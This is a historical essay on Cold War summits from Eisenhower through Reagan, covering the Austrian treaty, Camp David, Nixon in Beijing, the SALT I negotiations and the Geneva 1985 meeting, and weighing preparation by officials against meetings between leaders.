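The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had occupied Austria since 1945. *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* (Bischof 1992) describes the resumption of treaty talks after Stalin's death as a bargaining chip. Soviet officials refused to return to the existing forum or work from the American draft. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov insisted that the four powers keep troops in Austria until they had made peace with Germany.

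In February 1955 Molotov suddenly announced that the Austrian question should be solved soon. Austrian leaders went to Moscow in April and promised that Austria would be neutral, like Switzerland. On 15 May the foreign ministers of Austria and the four powers signed the State Treaty in Vienna. It restored Austrian independence, prohibited union with Germany and required Austria to pay $152 million and ten million tons of oil to get back the businesses that the Soviet Union had seized. The treaty does not mention neutrality, because the Western powers wanted Austria to choose it freely. The Austrian parliament declared neutrality in October.

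On 10 May, once he could see that Moscow would sign, Eisenhower approved an invitation to a four-power summit, which Moscow accepted on 26 May. On these dates alone, his policy looks like a clear success for preconditions, because he demanded a substantial concession, Moscow made it, and the leaders then met.

The rest of the timetable suggests that Eisenhower's demand had limited influence, since it had stood for almost two years without moving the Soviet government. West Germany's position then changed in the winter of 1954 to 1955. The first plan for rearming it had failed in the French parliament, but in the autumn of 1954 the Western allies agreed to bring it directly into NATO, and the French National Assembly approved this in December. Wolfgang Mueller's *Soviet-Austrian relations 1945‒1955* concludes that Moscow hurried to settle the Austrian question mainly to stop Austria from following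 West Germany into the alliance.

Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, reached the same conclusion and sent it to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on 8 April 1955. A neutral Austria would also force NATO transports between Munich and Verona to take a long detour. Mueller adds several smaller motives. The seized businesses had started to lose money, Yugoslavia wanted Soviet troops out of Austria before it would reconcile with Moscow, and Khrushchev could use the issue to weaken his rival Molotov. In this account, a summit was a welcome side effect.

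Mueller, citing Thomas Angerer's research on French policy, writes that in early 1955 Moscow received further signals from the West that it would have to settle the Austrian question before it could have a summit. The Soviet leaders badly wanted that summit, which would be the first since the war and would end their isolation. But Austria also had something to offer them. Michael Gehler recounts that the Austrian government had been testing since 1953 whether a promise to stay out of alliances would persuade the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops.

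Eisenhower's condition probably made withdrawing from Austria slightly more attractive to Khrushchev, who already had good reasons to do it. That would also explain why the concession did little to predict what came next. Withdrawal kept Austria out of NATO, so Khrushchev could agree to it without intending to compromise over Germany.

Eisenhower's position had changed as well. The French had nearly ratified the new agreements on West Germany, so a summit could no longer endanger them. Baehler adds that Eisenhower did not want to look like an obstacle to peace while Moscow was signing treaties.

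### Geneva, July 1955

The four leaders met in Geneva from 18 to 23 July, with Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, formally heading his delegation. Western officials had prepared at length, with working groups meeting in London, Washington and Paris to draft common positions, but almost all of this effort went into getting the Americans, British and French to agree with one another. Their foreign ministers met Molotov in San Francisco in June, but only to complete the arrangements.

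The dispute at Geneva was about which issue to settle first. Bulganin wanted a European security treaty first and German reunification afterwards. The Western leaders replied that Europe was insecure because Germany was divided, so reunification had to come first. The foreign ministers spent two days trying to write instructions for their follow-up conference and failed. On the last afternoon, the leaders took over and agreed on a text that gave the two subjects equal weight.

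The leaders had broken a deadlock that their ministers could not break, but they did so by leaving the disputed question open. In his closing statement, Bulganin ignored the agreed text. The Soviet delegation ignored it too when the foreign ministers met again in October and November, and the ministers settled neither German reunification nor European security. The leaders had sent disarmament to a United Nations subcommittee and contacts between East and West to a group of experts.

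Eisenhower's best-known contribution was his surprise Open Skies proposal, under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. A few close advisers had kept the idea from the State Department bureaucracy, and the allies had received only hints. The Soviet delegation objected that the plan would legitimise spying. Baehler thinks Eisenhower meant the offer sincerely, but presenting it without warning at a summit gave Soviet officials no chance to study it before their leaders had to respond in public.

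The leaders did learn something about each other. The Americans realised that Khrushchev, not Bulganin, was in charge. The Soviet delegation seemed reassured when Eisenhower said that the United States would never attack. The press wrote of a "spirit of Geneva", which the participants thought exaggerated.

### Berlin and the invitation to Khrushchev

By 1958 Khrushchev wanted another summit, but the Western governments would not agree to one without serious preparation. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that Khrushchev was accusing the West of delay just when it had proposed a way to prepare.

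In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new arrangement for Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany where they still kept troops. If they refused, he said, he would give East Germany control of the routes into the city. Eisenhower responded that he would agree to a summit only if Khrushchev withdrew the threat, lower-level talks clarified the issues, and the Soviet side showed some flexibility.

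These terms were much easier for Moscow to satisfy than the deeds demanded in 1953. The first required Khrushchev only to withdraw a threat he had just made, so he could get a summit without giving up anything he had held before November. By the spring he was already saying that the deadline had never been firm and that results would come only when the leaders met. "Let's put in the heavyweights," he said, according to Time's *the nation toward the summit*.

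The foreign ministers met in Geneva in May 1959 and made little progress. In June Eisenhower warned Khrushchev in a secret letter that he would not attend a summit unless the ministers did better. According to Time, he told reporters that he saw no use in expecting a harvest without planting and tilling.

Eisenhower also wanted to invite Khrushchev to the United States. In Baehler's account, Eisenhower assumed the visit would depend on progress in Geneva, as the four-power summit did, but never said so explicitly. Robert Murphy, the diplomat who delivered the invitation through the Soviet deputy premier Frol Kozlov, did not understand this and left out the condition. Eisenhower discovered the misunderstanding on 22 July, the day after Khrushchev accepted.

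The original papers, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, support the outline of this story but reflect better on Murphy. On 10 July Eisenhower told the department to revise a letter for Khrushchev and a talking paper for Murphy. The next day Acting Secretary of State Douglas Dillon sent both texts to Eisenhower, who initialled the covering note. On 12 July (the 1983 study puts the visit in June), Murphy went to the Soviet mission in New York, gave Kozlov the sealed letter and read him the talking paper word for word.

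The letter contains no condition. The talking paper contains one, but it clearly applies only to the four-power summit. Eisenhower would support holding that summit in Quebec if the foreign ministers made enough progress in Geneva to justify it. The invitation to Camp David is ambiguous. "If that should be agreeable" to Khrushchev, Eisenhower would like to see him there informally before the Quebec meeting. An American could take this to mean that the Camp David visit depended on the Quebec meeting, and therefore on progress in Geneva. Khrushchev took it as two separate offers. He accepted the visit at once and argued that a failure in Geneva would make a summit more necessary than ever.

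Murphy's instructions never clearly included the condition on the visit, so he did not drop it. Eisenhower had apparently seen the wording. He may have thought the condition was obvious, or he may have noticed the problem only when Khrushchev accepted.

By then the invitation was hard to withdraw. On 29 July Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that progress in Geneva would greatly improve American opinion of the visit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Herter* (1959). Eisenhower still hoped for progress but no longer required it for the visit. He still refused a four-power summit, but on 3 August he announced the exchange of visits. The Geneva conference ended two days later without an agreement on Berlin.

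Eisenhower may have given away some bargaining power by inviting Khrushchev to America, since Khrushchev might have made concessions to get the visit. In the month he received the invitation, Khrushchev postponed a tour of Scandinavia, blaming hostile activity there. He later admitted that this was an excuse to free himself for the American trip.

### Camp David, September 1959

Eisenhower and Khrushchev talked at Camp David on 26 and 27 September. The American briefing papers contained no new proposals, and Eisenhower spent most of the time on Berlin. He told Khrushchev that the American public would not understand if they moved on to other subjects while the city was under threat.

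Khrushchev gave way on the deadline. He and Eisenhower agreed that talks on Berlin should not go on indefinitely but would have no fixed time limit. Khrushchev would not put this in the joint communiqué because he thought the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, would proclaim it a victory. Eisenhower announced the understanding to the press, and Khrushchev confirmed it after he got home. This was safer than an ordinary spoken understanding because both leaders stated it in public.

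Eisenhower had not intended to meet Khrushchev without progress first, but the meeting therefore produced some of the progress he wanted, which three months of talks between foreign ministers had failed to do. This is probably the best evidence from these years for letting leaders meet first, though the gain was small. The original deadline had passed in May without any Soviet action, and Khrushchev had given up none of his aims in Berlin.

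The visit and the Geneva talks were enough for Eisenhower. Baehler writes that they "seemed to meet" his three conditions, although they had resolved nothing. In December the Western leaders invited Khrushchev to Paris.

### Paris, May 1960

Western working groups again spent months preparing common positions on Germany, disarmament and relations with the East. By the spring everybody could see that the two sides were far apart. Khrushchev expected movement on Berlin, and the British and French were inclined to negotiate, but Eisenhower and Adenauer were not. This was the one summit that Rusk had declined to criticise in his essay against summit diplomacy.

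On 1 May a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 aircraft, and by 7 May Moscow had revealed that it was a spy plane. When the four leaders met on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower apologise, promise not to repeat the flights and punish the people responsible. Eisenhower told his advisers that these demands were "wholly unacceptable", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Khrushchev did not return the next day, and the summit ended before reaching its agenda. Eisenhower's planned visit to the Soviet Union was also cancelled.

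Khrushchev had now set a precondition of his own, but by demanding a public apology he made it very hard for Eisenhower to accept. Eisenhower might have been able to promise privately to stop the flights, but he could hardly apologise in front of his allies and then negotiate over Berlin. American participants later suspected that Khrushchev had already concluded that he would gain nothing in Paris and had used the U-2 as a pretext for ending the summit. This was a guess about his motives, though the rigid American position on Berlin lends it some support.

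If they were right, a quieter response to the aircraft would have saved the meeting but not produced an agreement. Western officials had worked hard on their papers, but they had prepared nothing that Khrushchev was likely to accept.

### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy came into office believing that Khrushchev doubted American willingness to fight for vital interests, and he thought he could correct this only in person. In March 1961 his ambassador delivered a letter proposing an informal exchange of views. Kennedy loosely conditioned a June meeting on progress towards a settlement in Laos, where the Soviet Union was supporting communist forces, and on Moscow not provoking crises elsewhere.

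In April a US-sponsored invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed, and Kennedy stopped pursuing the meeting until the Soviet government raised it again in May. He then wanted to wait a week or two for results from a conference on Laos, due to open on 20 May, but he announced the summit on 19 May.

Landa calls Kennedy "extremely well-prepared" for Vienna, although people often describe the meeting as unprepared. Kennedy read the records of earlier conversations with Khrushchev and was still studying on the plane. His briefing material included an 11-page profile that called Khrushchev an "uninhibited ham actor". But officials had no draft on Berlin or nuclear tests for the two leaders to finish, and Kennedy told his press secretary that they were unlikely to achieve much.

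Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what the meeting with Khrushchev was for. The State Department wanted Kennedy to impress Khrushchev with American resolve. George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia and a leading Soviet expert, thought Khrushchev already knew that the United States would react if challenged. He also thought Khrushchev would benefit from some outside help against harder-line communists. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, expected Khrushchev to want a pleasant meeting.

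Kennedy and Khrushchev's meeting in Vienna was unpleasant. They made some progress on Laos, but Khrushchev renewed his threat to sign a treaty with East Germany, which ended the understanding reached at Camp David about twenty months earlier. His intransigence shocked Kennedy, who ordered a military build-up. In August the East Germans began to build the Berlin Wall.

According to Landa, some scholars believe that the build-up helped to produce the Wall. Some also think that Kennedy overreacted to a verbal beating at the summit and became too aggressive towards communist movements elsewhere, especially in Vietnam. Landa also raises the possibility that Kennedy may have deliberately given journalists too grim a picture of Khrushchev at the summit to win support for higher defence spending and a firm line on Berlin.

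It is hard to blame the Berlin crisis on poor preparation. Foreign ministers had discussed the city for much of the summer of 1959, and Western experts had worked on it again before the Paris summit. They did not find a compromise, because Khrushchev wanted to change the city's status and the Western governments did not. Shortly after the Paris summit collapsed, he said that another would be needed within eight months to discuss his deadline. He would probably have revived the threat in 1961 whether or not he met Kennedy.

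A different format could still have reduced the harm. If Khrushchev had made his threat to an ambassador, Washington would have had days to consider it. In Vienna, Kennedy had to answer in person while in severe pain from a back injury. An agreed agenda might at least have warned him that the meeting would turn into an argument about Berlin.

The U.S. Department of State study lists four agreements that eased tension in these years, none of which leaders started or concluded at a summit: a programme of exchanges in 1958, the Antarctic Treaty, the hotline and the limited ban on nuclear tests. The study covers only the American side, and Kennedy and Khrushchev did discuss a test ban in Vienna two years before their governments signed one. But three of the four summits between 1955 and 1961 centred on Berlin or Germany, and the fourth would have if Khrushchev had stayed. The agreements, by contrast,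 dealt with subjects on which both governments could gain without either giving up its position in Europe.

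## Nixon in Beijing and Moscow, 1972

President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and Moscow in May. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, prepared both summits in secret and kept the State Department out of much of the work. In Beijing, Nixon and the Chinese leaders began a new relationship without settling their main dispute, over Taiwan. In Moscow, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed the first agreements to limit their countries' long-range nuclear missiles and the defences against them. Those agreements needed exact numbers and definitions, so excluding specialists did more harm in Moscow than in Beijing.

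### The price of an invitation to Beijing

In 1971 the United States still recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of China. American diplomats had held 134 meetings with envoys of the People's Republic since 1955, which Kissinger mocked as "sterile", according to The Wire China. Their low level was only part of the problem, because for most of that time neither government had much reason to compromise. By 1971, though, China feared the Soviet Union, and Nixon wanted help getting out of Vietnam.

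According to the Nixon Foundation, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited Kissinger on 2 June 1971 to come to China secretly to prepare for a visit by Nixon. Both sides therefore wanted a summit before they had discussed what it would produce. Kissinger flew in from Pakistan on 9 July and spent 17 hours with Zhou.

Zhou started with Taiwan. Kissinger's report to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1971), lists what Zhou required for diplomatic relations. Washington would have to recognise Taiwan as a province of China and the People's Republic as China's only legitimate government, withdraw its forces from the area, and treat its defence treaty with Taiwan as invalid. Zhou at first wanted recognition before the summit, but he settled for making it the eventual goal after Kissinger said Nixon would accept no conditions.

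In return for waiting, Zhou asked for assurances that the United States would not support "two Chinas" or a separate Taiwan, back the island's independence movement, or let Japanese troops move in. Kissinger said this would be American policy, though Washington might be unable to control some events on Taiwan. He added that about two-thirds of the American forces there were connected with the Vietnam War and could leave once it ended.

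Nixon got his invitation, along with some softer promises from Zhou. Zhou said China would try to keep any change in Taiwan's status peaceful, would talk to North Vietnam after the announcement, and would not invite other American politicians before Nixon. He also dropped his preference for Nixon to meet the Soviet leaders first.

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes from the documents that the trip could not have happened without general agreement on Taiwan, though Kissinger's memoirs gave a different impression. Kissinger could still say that he had refused every precondition. According to Dawn, a transcript declassified decades later shows that he promised on the first day not to support Taiwanese independence.

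Secrecy made this bargain much easier. Nixon could hardly have given the same assurances in public, with Taiwan's supporters in Congress watching, just to get an invitation. He also gave up fairly little at the time, because Taiwan's own rulers opposed independence and he already intended to bring troops home from Vietnam.

The opening also had a downside that Kissinger and Zhou had not bargained over. Kissinger's second visit, in October 1971, coincided with the United Nations debate on which government should hold China's seat. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) reports that George H. W. Bush, then the US ambassador to the UN, warned Nixon that the timing would hurt his own efforts to save Taiwan's place. Nixon kept to the schedule, and the General Assembly expelled Taiwan while Kissinger was on his way home. Beijing might well have won anyway,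 because it had so much support among poorer countries.

### Stating disagreements side by side

During the October visit, Kissinger and Zhou spent nearly ten hours and seven drafts on a communiqué for a summit four months away. Kissinger wanted to stress agreement and play down disagreements. Zhou disliked the false harmony of Soviet-style communiqués and wanted to state the disagreements openly. In the draft they worked out, each government gave its own views on disputed subjects, and a shared section covered what both accepted.

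This method let the two governments issue one document without either persuading the other about Vietnam or Korea. Each could also show allies and critics at home that it had not abandoned its position. The American and Chinese readouts after Woodside also gave two versions, but the governments wrote those separately, whereas each side had read the other's part of the communiqué before publication.

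Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, went to Beijing in January 1972 to complete the arrangements for Nixon's February visit. He told Zhou that China's "future viability" mattered greatly to the United States and offered intelligence on Soviet forces. Zhou replied angrily that a country depending on outsiders for its survival would be a "protectorate or colony", as Burr and colleagues recount. The mistake would have been worse if Nixon had made it at the summit.

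When Nixon arrived on 21 February, the two sides had not yet agreed on the wording on Taiwan. He met Mao Zedong, China's leader, that day, but Mao kept to generalities and left the bargaining to Zhou. Two days later Kissinger was still discussing the communiqué with Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. In the final text, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait considered Taiwan part of one China, and said it did not challenge this view. It called for a peaceful settlement and named the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan as an ultimate objective, but set no date.

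State Department officials saw the draft communiqué only after the Chinese leadership had approved it. They noticed that it reaffirmed American defence commitments to Japan and South Korea but left out the treaty with Taiwan. Kissinger had to reopen negotiations on one of the last nights of the trip, and the final version mentioned none of these treaties. An official who knew the region could have caught the omission months earlier.

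Robert Hormats, who helped plan the 1972 Beijing summit as the National Security Council's senior economic adviser, credits its success to meticulous preparation and to how precisely both sides stated their positions. In *The Promise and Peril of U.S.-China Summitry* (2026), which Foreign Affairs published just before Trump's trip to Beijing, he says Chinese officials think progress at a summit requires months of negotiation beforehand. They want senior advisers to put the main results into a draft communiqué or a few precise agreements, which leaves the leaders time for deeper conversation.

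In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America at 250*, the historian Jeremi Suri says he knows of no visits that American leaders made without an agreed agenda other than Kissinger's and Nixon's. This is closer to the truth for Kissinger's first trip, though he brought a seven-point agenda, which Zhou went through with him. It does not fit Nixon's visit, for which officials had been drafting the communiqué since October.

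Hormats has a reason to praise the planning, since he took part in it, but the drafting history supports him. Beijing is still an awkward example for anyone who wants officials to finish their work before leaders agree to meet, because the preparation came after both sides had decided on a summit. Kissinger and Zhou also had direct authority from their leaders, which the diplomats in the 134 earlier meetings lacked.

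### Seven years to full relations

Nixon told the Chinese that he could not formally recognise their government in the next year and a half, according to The Diplomat (2021). The two countries opened liaison offices in 1973, but the Watergate scandal forced Nixon from office in 1974, and Zhou and Mao died in 1976. President Jimmy Carter established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979.

Carter's terms were close to what Zhou had demanded in July 1971. The United States recognised the People's Republic as China's sole legal government, withdrew its remaining forces from Taiwan and gave notice to end its defence treaty with the island. It did not fully accept China's claim to Taiwan, and Congress passed a law providing for continued arms sales to the island.

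China's habit of settling principles before details served it well. Zhou gave up immediate recognition but got agreement on a direction that later American governments followed. Nixon got a relationship with China that was useful against Moscow long before the United States had to make its full concessions in return. Neither leader had expected to resolve the dispute over Taiwan in a week, and it continues today.

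### Two sets of missile negotiators

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. Smith thought the timing was right because the Soviet Union was no longer far behind. He told WGBH in an interview that prospects for agreement are very poor when one side is superior. This is also the main objection to McGuire's plan to widen the American lead in AI. The two sides could also count each other's missile silos from space, so they did not need inspectors.

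The delegations negotiated over both offensive missiles and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot missiles down. If one side builds defences, the other has a reason to build more missiles to get through them. Moscow wanted to limit defences first, while Nixon wanted to use the planned American ABM system as a bargaining chip to stop the growth of Soviet missile forces.

American officials also made mistakes when no summit was involved. In April 1970 they offered to limit each side's missile defences to its capital, apparently expecting a refusal. The Soviet Union was already building defences around Moscow and liked the idea. The United States was building its defences around missile fields in the west, and Smith recalled spending months getting out of the offer.

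By January 1971 the talks had stalled, and Nixon and Kissinger turned to a back channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger proposed that the United States accept an ABM agreement if Moscow froze construction of new land-based missiles. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how the White House hid the back channel from the secretaries of state and defence and from Smith, who had been assigned to negotiate on the same subject.

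In May the two sets of talks overlapped when Semenov, on a boat trip with Smith, described a Soviet offer that closely resembled Kissinger's own secret proposal. Smith had never heard of the idea and reported it as new. A transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows Kissinger complaining to Dobrynin that he now had to answer Semenov through Smith without revealing that he already knew about the offer. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything.

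On 20 May 1971 Nixon and the Soviet government announced that they would work that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Smith had learned of this the day before. He complained in a note that the White House's drafting was "loose" and told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for it, according to *Gerard C. Smith*, a profile by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk.

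The understanding broke a deadlock by linking offensive and defensive weapons, but it left open how many defensive sites each side could have and whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines. The Soviet delegation soon argued that work on offensive weapons should wait until the ABM text was complete. Kissinger thought he had already ruled this out, but Dobrynin had resisted adding the word "simultaneously" to the Soviet letter, and Kissinger had settled for putting the American interpretation on record.

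### Berlin, China and a date for Moscow

Nixon took office hoping to use linkage to trade arms control for Soviet help elsewhere, above all in Vietnam. In practice, both governments used linkage in their negotiations with Britain and France over Berlin's status. Kissinger slowed the Berlin talks to get progress on limiting missiles, even though the delay might bring down the West German government. Moscow delayed agreeing on a summit date in order to get a Berlin settlement.

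In the spring of 1971, Kissinger told Nixon that they could "whipsaw" China and the Soviet Union. Nixon announced his visit to China on 15 July. The four powers reached an agreement on Berlin by September, and on 12 October Washington and Moscow announced a summit for May 1972. The sequence suggests that Kissinger was right about the summit, because if the Soviet government kept delaying, Nixon would now be dealing only with China.

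The opening to China explains only part of Moscow's behavior. Moscow had accepted the link between offensive and defensive weapons in May, two months before it learned of the visit. The Berlin agreement also gave the Soviet leaders something they had wanted for its own sake and removed their reason for delaying the summit.

Linkage helped Nixon much less in Vietnam. North Vietnam launched a major offensive on 30 March 1972, and in April American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours. Khrushchev had abandoned the Paris summit over one spy plane, but Brezhnev received Nixon two weeks after the mining began. Smith took this as proof that Moscow wanted an arms agreement.

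### What Kissinger settled in April, and what he did not

In *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), William Burr shows that the delegations negotiated most of the treaty word by word. By September 1971 they had a joint draft with the disputed parts in brackets. Much of the remaining work fell to a small group that included Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, and two Soviet officials, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov. Grinevsky and Kishilov secretly recorded the meetings so that the Soviet military could check what they had said.

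This group spent weeks discussing defences that did not exist yet, such as lasers. The Americans wanted to stop either side from using a new technology to avoid the limits. A Soviet negotiator objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". In early 1972 the two sides agreed that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, their governments would discuss how to limit them. An AI agreement would also face the problem of how to deal with technology that does not exist yet.

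In mid-April the delegations went skiing in Lapland. On the flight back, Garthoff and the two Soviets worked out a likely compromise on ABM sites. Each side would defend its capital and one missile field, with about 100 interceptors at each.

A few days later Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow. On 22 April Brezhnev read him a proposal that incorporated the compromise from the plane. Brezhnev called it a "reflection of your proposal to us". Kissinger was irritated but accepted the two sites. Two days later he cabled Nixon that progress on SALT was "100 percent due to the private channel and the meetings here". In the same cable, *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972), he admitted that the ABM proposal resembled what Smith had discussed with Semenov.

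Kissinger's claim was more accurate for submarine-launched missiles, but there he was partly fixing a problem he had created. In 1971 he had left the Soviets believing that the freeze could exclude these missiles. When Smith's delegation tried to include them in January 1972, the Soviets replied that the understanding with Dobrynin still applied. Kissinger then used the back channel to include the missiles, on terms that allowed the Soviets 62 submarines with 950 launchers. Burr says that Moscow had already wanted a fleet of this size.

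On 31 March, Nixon had asked Kissinger whether they even wanted submarine missiles included. Kissinger said he did not think so, but could not see how to go against the military chiefs. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), also by Krepon, quotes this exchange to show how unsure Nixon was about the substance.

### The last week

Nixon reached Moscow on 22 May with several points of SALT still unresolved. Smith and his delegation stayed in Helsinki because, in Burr's judgement, Nixon and Kissinger did not want to share the limelight. The previous October, Smith had read on a news ticker that the president might negotiate SALT in Moscow, and had complained to Kissinger about looking like a fool in front of Semenov.

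The deadline put pressure on both governments. Soviet negotiators had been trying to raise the proposed power limit for large radars, which could help guide a nationwide defence, from 3 million units to 50 million. Just before the summit, they accepted 3 million. The delegations in Helsinki also agreed that each side's two ABM sites must be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and the leaders readily accepted this.

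Submarines caused more trouble because the two sides had to decide which older boats and missiles counted towards the ceiling. That would determine how soon Moscow had to scrap old boats or missiles for each new submarine. Kissinger asked Smith for advice from a distance. Smith sent back conditions but warned that they were easier to state than to turn into a clear agreement, and said he could suggest nothing better in the little time Kissinger had given him.

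The delegation finally came to Moscow on 26 May, the day of the signing, while typists were still redoing parts of the ABM Treaty. The leaders signed that treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, known together as SALT I.

| What SALT I allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
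| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |

Each side had to dismantle older missiles to reach its submarine maximum, so the figures for land and sea cannot simply be added together. At those maximums, the United States would have 1,710 launchers in all and the Soviet Union 2,358. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both.

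### Submarines, silos and Kissinger's defence

Smith called Nixon and Kissinger's participation "random" and "somewhat erratic." According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, he wrote in his memoir that his delegates resented being "kept in the dark" and that the White House had ignored their expertise. The White House had to browbeat him and Secretary of State William Rogers into accepting Kissinger's terms on submarines.

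Kissinger replied that the United States was giving up very little. It had no active programme to build more submarine or land-based launchers, so the freeze stopped only Soviet construction. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a defence of the deal from Kissinger's office, conceded that Moscow might not have intended to build more land-based missiles but pointed out that it now could not do so for five years. Kissinger also argued that the United States needed fewer submarines to do the same job because its submarines could use bases in Europe.

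This is a good answer to complaints about unequal totals, but it does not explain why specialists had to be absent. Specialists could have pursued the same bargain and left fewer details unsettled. In June, after the leaders had signed, Kissinger was still promising Dobrynin copies of "clarifying statements" on submarine missiles that the White House was preparing for Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

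The agreement also banned new launchers for "heavy" land-based missiles without defining "heavy". The American delegation stated that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one, but the Soviet side did not accept this. Instead, both sides agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

That rule was looser than it looked because the text did not say whether a silo's depth and diameter could both grow by 15 percent. Making a cylindrical silo 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 15 percent, but making it 15 percent deeper and wider increases its volume by about 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). The SALT II treaty of 1979 replaced the rule with a 32 percent limit on volume increases, which is the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider without making it deeper.

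The Soviet Union then replaced light missiles with much larger new ones. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office acknowledges that the new missiles stayed within the SALT I limits, but they were accurate, carried several warheads each and threatened American silos.

The summit may not have caused the missing definition. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the ambiguities in SALT reflected Soviet strategic interests rather than accident. Semenov's delegation had already refused the American definition in Helsinki, so Smith might have done no better in Moscow. But Nixon wanted the agreements before the November election. Without that deadline, he could have kept pressing for a definition or refused to sign until he got one.

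### How long the agreements lasted

Congress approved SALT I almost unanimously, but its unequal limits angered many conservatives. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask for equal levels in any future treaty. To keep the Pentagon's support, Nixon backed its new weapons programmes, and he purged Smith's agency. Krepon blames Kissinger's secrecy for part of the backlash, but he also calls the agreements historic and says they prepared the way for better ones.

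The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe it until President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986. Smith said that year that the Soviet Union had built no new missile silos since 1972. He was even prouder of the ABM Treaty. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have 12,000 defensive missiles by 1975. It ended up with 100, after Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in 1974 to reduce each side to a single site.

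The treaty's careful drafting did not prevent later disputes. In the 1980s Reagan's lawyers argued that it allowed work on space-based defences, although several of its American negotiators said it did not. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice that the delegations had written into their draft in September 1971.

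## Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 to 1987

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, in Reykjavik in October 1986 and in Washington in December 1987. Their officials negotiated before and after each meeting, and during the Reykjavik summit they also worked through the night. For most of this time Gorbachev said he would cut Soviet missiles only if Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defense, partly based in space, that Reagan had announced in 1983. The Reykjavik summit failed over this condition, but Gorbachev eventually signed a missile treaty without it.

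### Geneva, November 1985

In January 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks, fourteen months after the Soviet delegation had walked out. Reagan wrote to Gorbachev on 11 March, the day Gorbachev took office, inviting him to Washington at the "earliest convenient opportunity". Gorbachev replied that they should meet to understand each other and need not sign major documents, according to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*. These dates do not fit John McCain's claim in the 2008 debate that Reagan waited for a reformer.

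Officials prepared badly for Geneva because the Americans disagreed among themselves. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger refused to negotiate over SDI, Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep it as a possible bargaining chip, and Reagan did not choose between their positions. The Americans therefore never produced a draft communiqué, and officials in Moscow wondered whether Washington was serious.

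Gorbachev proposed that both sides halve their nuclear arsenals if the United States abandoned SDI. He also hoped that Reagan would reaffirm the unratified SALT II treaty and return to the traditional reading of the 1972 ABM Treaty. He got none of this (National Security Archive, 2005).

After a private conversation by a fire, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to visit each other's capitals. They later issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The text, published by the Reagan Library (1985), also says that neither side will seek military superiority and that both will speed up the arms talks. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence about nuclear war in 2021, as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation notes, but it did not require Reagan or Gorbachev to give up any weapons.

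### Why Gorbachev put off Washington

The White House wanted a second summit soon, but Gorbachev saw little value in another general statement. In January 1986 he published a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, giving Reagan one day's notice. Weinberger and others called it a publicity stunt. Reagan shared the goal and told his officials to work out the details, but by September the talks in Geneva had produced nothing for the leaders to sign.

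Gorbachev increasingly needed results. He told his advisers that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already "at the limit of our capabilities". The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 had also shown him, on a small scale, what a nuclear war might do to Europe.

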